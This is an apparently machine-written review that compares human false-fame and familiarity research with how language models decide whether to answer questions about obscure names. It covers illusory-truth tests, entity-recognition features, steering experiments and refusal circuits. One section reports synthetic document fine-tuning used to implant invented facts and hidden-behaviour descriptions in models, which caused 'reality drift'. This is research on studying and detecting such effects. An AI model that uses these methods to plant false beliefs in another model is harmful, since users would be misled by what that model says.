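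Changing what people are thinking about can have a similar effect. Buchli (2019), in *False fame effects emerge following an internal context shift and are abolished*, found that participants who imagined their parents' home between the two lists later made more false-fame errors. The increase disappeared when they first recalled their thoughts and feelings from the start of the experiment. Restoring the original context apparently helped them remember where they had seen the names.

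Buchli's 2026 study varied the size of the shift, with 138 students in each of two experiments. In the first, students who read a textbook aloud between the lists called 22% of the old nonfamous names famous. The rate was 42% for those who drew a plan of their own home and 51% for those who drew their parents' home. In the second experiment, the rate was about 20% after reading, 46% after describing a holiday in the United States and 55% after describing one abroad. The rate for new nonfamous names stayed near 20%, so the shift affected only names that students had already seen.

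Buchli also found correlations of about 0.3 between the distance to the imagined place and the number of errors. Those correlations pooled the near and far groups, so they partly reflect the difference between the groups. The design also included a list of famous names, and Buchli notes that students may have confused the two lists, as many did in the forgetting experiment.

The effect extends beyond people's names. Vanhuele and Holden (1999), in *Know the name, forget the exposure*, found that hearing an invented brand name once could give people the impression a day later that the brand existed. This happened only when they paid deliberate attention to the names. Jacoby's participants with divided attention still had to read every name aloud, so both results fit the idea that a name needs a minimum of attention to become familiar.

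### From familiarity to false details

Participants in these experiments were never asked what Sebastian Weisdorf was famous for. Jacoby and colleagues wanted judgements based on familiarity, so they told participants in advance that they would not have to describe anyone's achievements. Other researchers have studied whether familiarity leads people to supply false details.

Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2022), in *Can cue familiarity during recall failure prompt illusory recollective experience?*, tested this with words. As Carlaw (2026) describes the method in *The Positivity Bias and Perceived Familiarity*, participants studied words such as PITCHFORK and PATCHWORK, each with an arrow, a background colour or a tone, and then saw nonsense cues such as POTCHBORK. When participants could not recall a studied word, cues that resembled more of the studied words still seemed more familiar.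 Participants also felt more strongly that they knew the accompanying detail for these cues, such as the arrow's direction, although their accuracy was close to chance. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, cite work by Huebert and colleagues as an example of a feeling of recollection without actual recollection.

This experiment manipulated familiarity, so it is better evidence that familiarity causes a false sense of knowing than a correlation would be. But a cue that resembles four studied words may also bring fragments of all four to mind. The false sense of knowing could come from those fragments and not from familiarity alone, as in Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing.

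People also make more wrong guesses when a cue is familiar. In a 2022 experiment that Carlaw reviews, participants saw celebrities wearing a hood and either a surgical mask or sunglasses. They were asked to type the person's name or, failing that, anything else about them, such as a film they had appeared in, but could leave the box blank if nothing came to mind. When they failed to identify a celebrity, they were more likely to type something wrong than to leave the box blank. These wrong answers are quite close to fabricated attributions, but participants knew real facts about many of the celebrities, so the errors could have come from half-remembered associations.

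Carlaw's own experiments avoided this problem by testing faces that participants had never seen. Participants first studied masked faces in various scenes. They then saw 60 new faces without masks, half of them smiling, along with a few faces they had studied. In the first experiment, 56 people rated how familiar each face seemed and typed the scene, if any, where they remembered seeing it. Earlier studies had found that smiling faces seem more familiar, so Carlaw expected smiles to increase both familiarity and false memories of a scene.

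Smiling and neutral faces seemed equally familiar in the first experiment, and they produced similar rates of false recollection in the second, which asked about curiosity instead of familiarity. However, faces rated more familiar in the first experiment did produce more false recollections in both. Individual answering habits can't fully explain this, because different people took part in the second experiment. But a new face that resembled a studied one could both seem familiar and bring the studied face's scene to mind. Because smiling didn't change how familiar the faces seemed, these results don't show whether familiarity caused the false details.

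### What false fame leaves unexplained

False fame, in which an unknown person seems known, is analogous to only part of the substitution error. If a little exposure makes a name seem familiar, we would expect a model to answer questions about such names when it ought to decline. But this doesn't predict which answer the model will give, so it doesn't explain why a famous entity replaces an obscure one.

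In the Karpathy example, familiarity with the name could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a paper title at all, but not why it chose a famous paper over an obscure or made-up one.

The experiments on false details do not test substitution either. In the word experiments, participants chose between two arrow directions, two colours or two tones, and neither option was much more familiar than the other. A test of substitution would need to offer both famous and obscure answers, and measure whether people chose the famous ones more often when the cue was made more familiar.

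People and models also differ in what could correct the mistake. A participant who remembers seeing Sebastian Weisdorf on the list can conclude that he isn't famous, because everyone on the list was nonfamous. A half-known name has usually appeared in a model's training data in ordinary text that doesn't say whether the person did anything notable. The main evidence against answering is that the model can retrieve nothing relevant, which is harder to detect than a memory that contradicts the impression of fame.

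### Repeating a claim inside a prompt

Researchers can expose a model to text either in a prompt or in training. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model can attend directly to the earlier text while it answers. Repetition in a prompt is therefore like a test that participants take with the study list still in front of them.

The main experiments of this kind concern the illusory-truth effect, in which people rate repeated claims as more likely to be true. Hasher and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 with students who rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes a 2023 replication by Griffin and colleagues on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Repetition made the model rate statements as more true but did not significantly affect its ratings of their interest, importance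 or sentiment, so Griffin and colleagues interpreted the effect as specific to truth.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer models in a simulated social media feed. Each model acted as a user who read five sets of four posts and could comment on them or share them. One statement appeared in every set. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The study collected 336,000 ratings of 100 statements and summarised the effect of repetition as

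repeated rating = unseen rating + offset + (unseen rating − 4) × tilt.

The offset is the change for a statement originally rated 4, the neutral point. The tilt measures how the change depends on the original rating. For example, with an offset of 0.5 and a tilt of −0.2, a statement rated 2 would rise to 2.9, and one rated 6 would rise to 6.1.

Three of the models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had positive offsets and negative tilts for truth, meaning that repetition raised their truth ratings, mostly for statements they had rated as unlikely. GPT-5 nano showed no reliable effect on truth, and tended to rate repeated statements as slightly less true. In Qwen, repetition raised ratings generally, which suggests a mere-exposure effect. In Llama, it raised truth ratings slightly but lowered the others. The researchers judged that only Gemma showed a genuine illusory-truth effect,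 although repetition raised its other ratings too.

These results give little support to a general rule that models are more likely to accept what they have seen before. The experiments also compared a statement that appeared five times with one that never appeared, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure. The models judged whole statements, so the results give no direct evidence about whether a familiar name makes a model more likely to answer.

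### Training on invented entities

Training experiments address the question more directly because they change what a model has stored. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers write many documents, such as articles and reports, that treat invented facts as true, then train a model further on them. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects a model's judgement of what exists in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*.

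The study compared the probabilities that the model gave to "real" and "fictional" after prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The score is the probability of "real" divided by the sum of the two, averaged over several wordings and system prompts (standing instructions to the model). Nutter and colleagues scored invented entities from the training documents, real entities such as penicillin, famous fictional ones such as Cyberdyne Systems, and made-up ones unrelated to the documents, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

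The main comparison is between two ways of training. The usual way is to train the chat model directly. The alternative, called grafting, is to train the base model, which has had no chat training, and then add the resulting parameter changes to the chat model. The table gives averages over four sets of documents, each describing a different hidden behaviour in an AI model. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

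| Model and training | Score for entities in the documents | Gap between real and made-up | Gap between real and fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no added training | 25.1 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, chat model trained | 95.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added training | 38.5 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat model trained | 94.8 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
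| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 81.2 |

Training made both models treat the entities in the documents as real. It also made unrelated names seem real, especially when the chat model was trained directly. In Qwen3 14B, the score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, and that for the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, from 3% to 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift.

Reality drift differs from false fame in which names it affects. In Buchli's experiments, false fame affected the names that students had seen and left new names almost unchanged. Directly training the chat model affected names unrelated to the training documents, so familiarity with those names can't easily explain the result. It looks more like a general shift towards answering "real", similar to people lowering their standard for calling any name famous.

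A second measure complicates this interpretation. Nutter and colleagues also trained linear probes for truth and applied them to statements that an entity exists. In Qwen3 14B, direct training shrank the gap between real and made-up entities on this measure too, from 30.0 to 9.7 points, but mainly by lowering the score for real entities from 76% to 60%. The score for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. The training may therefore have blurred the distinction in general, without making the model represent invented names the way it represents real ones.

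The order of training also matters. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen's base model on documents about one of the hidden behaviours before giving it chat training, which is closer to the order in which a model normally learns. This model gave entities in the documents a score of about 94%, compared with 53% for a control model trained on ordinary text instead. For unrelated made-up names, its score was only 5 points above the control's. Of these experiments, this one most resembles false fame, because the change was largely specific to entities in the documents. However, the chat training was much lighter than a commercial model's, so the difference might change with full chat training.

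In some of the experiments, a tag at the start of each document removed much of the drift. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found something similar with Qwen3 8B. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. Another model kept most of that ability despite training on far more documents. These covered roughly a thousand facts, and a tag before each document stated its fact. The model's training also included ordinary questions with answers from the original model, which may account for part of the difference.

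Sutradhar and Roger also give examples of models elaborating on false facts. When the prompt stated a false fact about an invented "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem", a trained Llama 3.1 8B model credited the theorem to Gustav Cassel, a real economist whom the prompt had not mentioned. For an invented "Steinmann thermal compression effect", a trained OLMo 2 7B model named a discoverer, Hermann Steinmann, apparently by extending the name in the prompt. Both models accepted the invented idea, but only the Llama model attributed it to a known scholar, which illustrates that accepting something as real doesn't determine what a model will say about it. These are individual answers, so they don't show how common either error is.

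### Training on names without facts

Neither training study separates exposure to a name from exposure to facts about the entity. The training documents mention invented entities repeatedly, but they also describe them and present them as real. A higher score for those entities could come from the repeated name, the description or both.

A closer counterpart to the false-fame experiments would train a model on names without facts about the people. Researchers could invent several hundred personal names, match them for length, number of tokens and apparent origin, and divide them at random into three groups. The first group would never appear in training. The second would appear only in lists, such as attendance sheets, some names once, some ten times, some a hundred times and so on. The third would appear in short biographies, at the same range of frequencies. Researchers would then train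 a second copy of the model with the groups exchanged, so that quirks of particular names could not produce the result.

The results of Nutter and colleagues suggest adding this material before chat training, to limit the model's general drift towards treating every name as real. The chat training would then need to teach the model to decline questions about unknown people, so that it has a normal tendency to decline that familiarity could weaken. This training would have to leave out all of the test names.

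The test would ask what each person had written, discovered or won, and record how often the model declined to answer. If recognition alone encourages answers, the model should decline less often for names from the bare lists than for names it has never seen, and the difference should grow with exposure. If it declines equally often for both but answers questions about people with biographies, the earlier exposure probably matters because it supplied facts. If refusals fall by a similar amount for all three groups, compared with a model without the added documents, that would suggest a general shift like reality drift.

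Researchers would also need to check that the bare lists taught the model no facts about the people named. An attendance sheet can hint at a person's occupation if the others on it work in the same field. Researchers could randomise the neighbouring names and then give the model multiple-choice questions about each person's occupation. If the lists taught it nothing about occupations, it should do no better on listed names than on unseen ones.

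The same design could test where the content of an answer comes from. Some of the names could appear in lists that include well-known scientists, still without saying what anyone listed had done. If the model then credited an invented person with the work of a scientist from the same list, association would explain the choice better than familiarity with the name. If it gave the same few famous works whichever scientists were listed, it would more likely be guessing from the form of the question.

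## How a model registers that it knows a name

Researchers look for a recognition signal inside a model by comparing its internal vectors for names it can and can't answer questions about. Much of this work follows Ferrando and colleagues, who found one feature in Gemma 2 that is active mostly on known names and another active mostly on unknown ones. Such features would correspond to familiarity in human memory if they depended on prior exposure to the name rather than on knowledge of facts about it.

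### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 to complete statements about each entity, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

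They then used sparse autoencoders to break each name's subject representation into features, and gave every feature a separation score:

separation score = share of known names on which the feature is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

If a feature is active on 170 of 200 known players and 20 of 200 unknown ones, its score for players is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. If the same feature is active on 60% of known songs and 25% of unknown songs, its score for songs is 0.35. The study ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that scored 0.5 on every type would rank above this one. To find features for unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, because those were not specific to names.

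In the smaller model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Features that worked for all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers, while earlier layers had weaker, more specialised ones. The signal is therefore available before attention heads in later layers extract facts about the name.

The features might instead respond to how predictable a name is, since a model can guess the next token of a famous title more easily than an obscure one's. The study tested this on ordinary web text. In the smaller Gemma model, the correlation between a token's predictability and the feature's activity was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature.

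The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns and gives the minimum possible share of titles that activated neither feature.

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active | Neither active (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
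| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% | 11% |

The known-entity features were mostly inactive, as they should have been. But the unknown-entity features failed to activate for between a quarter and a half of the new song titles, so a model can lack information about a name without registering it as unknown. Some titles may also have repeated those of older songs or used common phrases.

### What steering does

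The study found the features in base models and then used them to steer the chat versions. It tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, adding a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question. Adding the known-entity feature made it decline only slightly less often than usual, although in one example it invented an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

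This asymmetry might arise because the model declines only about a third of such questions without steering, which leaves less room for refusals to fall than to rise. However, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B declines many more, and its known-entity feature did not reduce refusals either. Adding to the recognition signal therefore has much less effect than the simplest version of the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

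Removing the unknown-entity feature had a larger effect. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, the model refused much less often. In these models, a name may lead to an answer mainly because nothing marks it as unknown. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work differently. It tends to decline by default, and features for known names suppress that tendency.

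Steering also changes how strongly later attention heads attend to the name. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 extract attributes of many kinds of entity, such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to the name's vector changes the name's key and reduces this attention, even for a known name. Adding the known-entity feature increases the attention.

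To check that this effect was specific to these features, the study compared each one with ten random features on 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them did in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than all ten did in Llama and more than nine did in the smaller Gemma model, but more than only one did in the larger Gemma model.

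The recognition signal may therefore affect retrieval as well as the decision to answer. If a model wrongly registers an obscure name as known, its attention heads may collect more from the name's vector, including any weak or misleading associations stored there. The objection that steering was too strong applies somewhat less to the attention results, because the averaged measurements in Gemma used a strength of 100, compared with 400 to 550 in the refusal experiments.

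### Steering within the normal range

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the two Gemma features matter at the values they normally take. They first repeated the original tests. On 800 entities that the original study had set aside for testing, the AUROC for separating known from unknown names was 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. AUROC is the chance that a feature ranks a randomly chosen known name and a randomly chosen unknown name in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

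Che and Li then steered with the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 400 on 400 questions about unknown entities. The model declined 79% of the questions, up from 33%. The original study had counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which gave 92% on the same steered answers. The near-total refusal in the original study may therefore partly reflect how it counted refusals, though Che and Li also used the lowest strength in the original range.

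Steering had raised the feature's value to about 118, whereas its highest natural value on another 400 questions was 32. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Setting it to 118 raised them by 12 points. These two edits changed only the last token of the name. The original method also changed the tokens after it and raised refusals by 46 points, so much of its effect probably came from those later tokens.

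Che and Li also paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown entities. The model declined the unknown-entity questions 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-entity questions into the known-entity ones reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of the gap for the unknown-entity feature and 20% for the known-entity feature. None of these effects was clearly different from zero, but because the sample was small, each feature could still account for a quarter or more of the gap.

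The researchers found larger effects with a broader measure of recognition than with a single feature. This measure was the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from unknown-entity questions into known-entity questions reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but copying from known to unknown removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Information about whether a name is known can clearly affect whether a model declines to answer, but a single feature seems to carry little of that information, and other parts of the model may compensate when researchers change it in one place.

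Other replications also found that a feature can detect unknown names without controlling the answer. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, studied Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The feature that best separated known from unknown entities had an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 features at once made the model fabricate more, raising the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and cutting correct answers from 8% to none. But the model gave so few correct answers before the removal that the test provides little evidence about how it retrieves facts when it does well.

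Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards, a linear probe could perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. This may be partly because the invented names, such as "Norlandia", often look invented. Multiplying the activity of one feature for unknown names by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused to answer. However, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found directions associated with fabricated facts about unknown entities and used them to change the model's behaviour with little disruption. Steering results in this area depend heavily on which direction researchers choose, and on where and how strongly they apply it.

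### Recognition or retrieval

The original study defined "known" by correct answers, so it can't show whether its known-entity feature responds to recognition or to retrievable facts. A name that was common in the training data but about which the model could recall no facts would have gone into the unknown group, and any feature active on such names would have had a lower separation score. The selection procedure therefore favoured features that track whether the model can retrieve facts over features that respond to every familiar name. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that some labels are wrong, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or store facts that the questions didn't cover.

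Discarding the names with one correct answer made the contrast sharper than it is in practice. A researcher about whom the model has stored perhaps one fact would probably have fallen into the discarded group or the unknown group. The separation score also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so it can't show whether recognition increases gradually as a name becomes better known. Galeone and colleagues found that recognition probably does increase this way. One attention head in layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B distinguished common real entities from obscure real ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993.

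Researchers could choose a better sample of names by measuring recognition and retrieval separately. They could test recognition by asking a model to pick out the real name among invented ones with similar spelling, and test retrieval by asking about attributes as before. With a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, they could also match names by how often they occur in that text. The most informative names would be those the model can pick out but can't answer any questions about, perhaps photographers whose names appear in thousands of captions. If the known-entity feature is active on those names, it responds to recognition. If it is inactive on them but active on equally frequent names with stored facts, it responds to retrieval.

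Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, comes closer to separating the two by selecting names for their fame and measuring answers afterwards. Brzezinka tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each set had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the model answered, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its feedforward activity was in a few neurons. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every set and model. It separated famous names from real but obscure ones about as well, so it wasn't only detecting invented spellings.

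Answers about the famous athletes improved much more with size than the recognition signal did:

| Bielik model | Famous athletes answered fully correctly, strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's recognition signal therefore distinguished famous athletes from unknown ones even though the model couldn't describe them reliably. The model still had some facts about the famous athletes. Small models mostly failed by identifying an athlete correctly and then inventing achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Strict marking also counted some answers as wrong because they were cut short. The recognition signal was already almost perfect in the smallest model, so the study couldn't show whether recognition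 also improved with size.

The signal almost never led the Bielik models to decline to answer. Brzezinka found two refusals and one evasive reply among 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

Testing two names for the same entity also separates recognition from stored facts, because the facts don't change. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B about 500 such pairs, for example the genre of a video game called either "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the known-entity feature's value. Copying the whole vector from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of the accuracy gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none. The common name's vector must therefore contain something else that gives the model access to the facts. The result also suggests that, within its normal range, the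 known-entity feature has little effect on accuracy through the attention heads.

A separate signal seems to relate more closely to errors. Ferrando and colleagues removed the questions that a chat model declined and looked for features that differed between its correct and incorrect answers, measured at the end of the prompt. In the earlier Gemma 2B, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100, which means it misranks a correct and an incorrect answer about a quarter of the time. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The model therefore has some information about whether its answer is likely to be wrong, in addition to whether it knows the name. Brzezinka also found errors harder to detect than unknown names, and the measure of concentrated activity detected them no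 better than the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer.

These signals don't depend on English. Brzezinka's prompts and models were Polish, and *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) searched in several languages for a signal that distinguishes questions a model can answer from those it can't. It found the signal in the middle and upper-middle layers for every language tested, in a form similar enough to transfer from one language to another. That study labelled whole questions, so its signal may reflect retrieval more than recognition of a name.

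### Names that nearly match a famous one

Ferrando and colleagues found the unknown-entity feature active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The model had registered by the middle layers that these names differed from the famous ones, despite a nearly identical spelling or, for the song, a famous band in the same sentence. If the model had simply mistaken them for the famous names, which is one possible reason for substituting a famous entity, the known-entity feature should have been active instead.

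These examples count against simple confusion, but they are illustrations rather than a measured sample. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested commercial models on a much larger set of such names. For each of 995 widely viewed public figures, they created up to four controls: a name one edit away from the real one, a name sharing only the first name, a name sharing only the surname, and an unrelated name. Given the real names on their own, three models recognised 93% to 99% of the figures. Running the same set through an open model would show how often the unknown-entity feature detects a small change in a name, and whether it fails more often for the most famous people.

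Registering a name as unknown also doesn't remove facts about a similarly named famous person from the name's vector. For example, "Michael Joordan" could activate the unknown-entity feature while its vector still promotes words about basketball. The model might then decline to answer, or it might give facts about Michael Jordan if something else led it to reply.

Uncommon names may be more open to this kind of confusion. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tried to recover a full name from the vector at its last token. The vector in the middle layers was enough for frequent names but did not hold the whole of less common ones, though the model could still copy them accurately from the prompt. A model can therefore repeat an obscure name correctly in its answer while retrieving facts from a vector that only partly identifies the person.

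In one case, strong steering led the model to replace a name in the question. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, it said Berlin, and when they steered with the unknown-entity feature at moderate strengths, it said it had no information. At strengths of 800 and above, it began to discuss a "Leo Barnhart" instead, but those replies were partly garbled, so this example shows little about ordinary errors.

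### Neurons tied to single entities

The known-entity feature is active on many names, so it can't distinguish between them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for individual feedforward neurons that identify particular entities. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

The researchers chose 200 popular entities and gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured every neuron at the last token of the name, relative to its usual activity on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

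stability score = (average activity)² / standard deviation across the prompts.

A neuron with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 4 scores 16, so the best neuron is both strongly and consistently active. For 99% of the entities, the best neuron in Qwen2.5 7B was in the first six of 28 layers, much earlier than the known-entity features in Gemma.

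Suppressing some of these neurons affected the model's recall of facts about one entity and left its recall for others almost unchanged. When the researchers multiplied the activity of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, a score for recalling facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a substantial effect on their own entity without disrupting the model in general. Multiplying by a negative number makes a neuron add the opposite of its usual content instead of just switching it off, so the effect may overstate how much the model normally depends on that neuron.

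Activating a neuron could also make the model recall facts about an entity the prompt did not name. The researchers replaced the name in each question with "X", gave that token an average entity vector, and then activated one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked a correct answer among its top five next tokens when the real name was present. With the right neuron active, a correct answer was in the top five for 63% of these questions, compared with 2% when another entity's neuron was active. The researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity separately, which probably raised the success rate.

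Results from other model families were considerably weaker, although all the models had candidate neurons.

| Model | Entities (of 200) whose neuron passed the suppression test | Of those, entities recalled by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In Qwen2.5, different forms of a name often had the same best neuron. This was true of most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", of "FBI" and its full name, and of "Paris" in several scripts. This seems to conflict with the result for "Michael Joordan", which Gemma registered as unknown. The difference between the models may explain this, but both results could also hold in one model if an early neuron linked the misspelling to the famous person and a later feature marked the name as unfamiliar. This would help when a user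 makes a typing error, but it would also make the famous person's facts available to the model when it is asked about an obscure person with a similar name. Testing this would require measuring both signals on the same names.

Yona and colleagues also list a few pairs of entities that share a neuron in Qwen2.5: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the vector at the end of the name, so the shared neuron may identify that word more than the entity. But other names that share an ending, such as Mexico and New Mexico, have separate neurons. Suppressing the neuron for Troy disrupted recall about the city but did not pass the same test for Helen, so the model must identify Helen largely by other means. Those means are probably weak for a little-known entity,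 so the model could instead retrieve facts about a better-known entity that shares its neuron.

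## How recognising a name stops a model from declining to answer

Chat models learn in training to say when they don't know something, so they may either answer or decline a question about an obscure person. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name seems to matter mainly because it turns off a tendency to decline that is otherwise active. Lindsey and colleagues found this by tracing the model's computation on questions about Michael Batkin, Michael Jordan, Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy.

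Lindsey and colleagues' method produces an attribution graph, a map of how features influenced one another and the model's output of a particular word. They trained a set of 30 million features to reproduce the output of the model's feedforward blocks. They then ran each prompt with these features in place of the blocks, keeping the attention weights that the original model had computed. Few features are active at once, so people can trace how each one affects later features and the output. The features reproduce the blocks' output imperfectly, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

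### Declining by default

When Lindsey and colleagues asked for Michael Batkin's sport in one word, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. In the graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but they were outweighed by another group that promoted the apology, which the researchers call "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or says that it has too little information.

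The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model starts with some push towards declining. They also received input from "unknown name" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activated the "unknown name" features, which suggests that these are also active by default whenever a name appears. On this account, the model declines unless something prevents it, so it doesn't have to detect that Batkin is obscure.

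Jordan's name activated features specific to him, which activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, so the model replied "Basketball" instead of declining to answer.

Most of the interventions supported this circuit. When the researchers activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But the circuit also predicts that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question would make the model decline, and it did not. Jordan's known-entity features may have been strong enough to keep the "can't answer" features inactive, or the "unknown name" features may contribute less than they appear to in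 the graph.

Ferrando and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in Gemma 2, where the unknown-entity feature had a much larger effect. Models may therefore differ in which of the two signals has more control over refusals.

### Batson and Karpathy

In the other two cases, the researchers asked the same question with different names. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name one. The assistant features and two features for unknown names promoted the "can't answer" features, and none of the known-answer features were active. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became less active and the model made up an answer. Stronger activation had a larger effect.

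When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the 2012 paper that introduced the image-recognition system AlexNet. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active again, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer.

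Together with the Batson result, this is the strongest direct evidence that recognising a name can lead a model to answer without the fact it needs. The two interventions had opposite effects, as that explanation predicts, and neither changed the name or the question.

It is less clear what the model lacked in the Karpathy case. Lindsey and colleagues inferred from the wrong answer that the model had not stored the right one. But Karpathy has written well-known papers, and the model may have stored a title that it failed to retrieve. Some of the active features were for known answers, so they may have indicated that an answer was available as well as that the name was familiar. Researchers could compare this question with one about Karpathy that the model answers correctly, such as his field of research. If the same features were equally active on both, they would be responding to the name.

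### Deciding to answer and choosing the answer

The circuit doesn't explain why the model chose the AlexNet paper, because the known-answer features seem to contain no information about what the answer should be. In the Batkin case, activating them made the model name an arbitrary sport, presumably because the sport features were already promoting sports and an apology was no longer the more likely response.

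Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the model was going to answer, the AlexNet paper was a plausible guess, because Karpathy is a deep-learning researcher and the paper is famous in that field. They focused on why the model failed to decline, so they didn't test this explanation. Karpathy's name might have directly made the model more likely to name the paper, if the two often appear in the same texts. Or the name might have supplied only his field, and the model then gave that field's best-known paper, as it might for any deep-learning researcher whose name it recognises but whose papers it can't recall. Asking about many such researchers would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should keep naming the AlexNet paper if only the field matters.

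Recognition can also make a wrong stored answer available. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small follow-up to this work, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering the recognition features still affected this answer. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that recognition influences whether the model answers, correctly or not.

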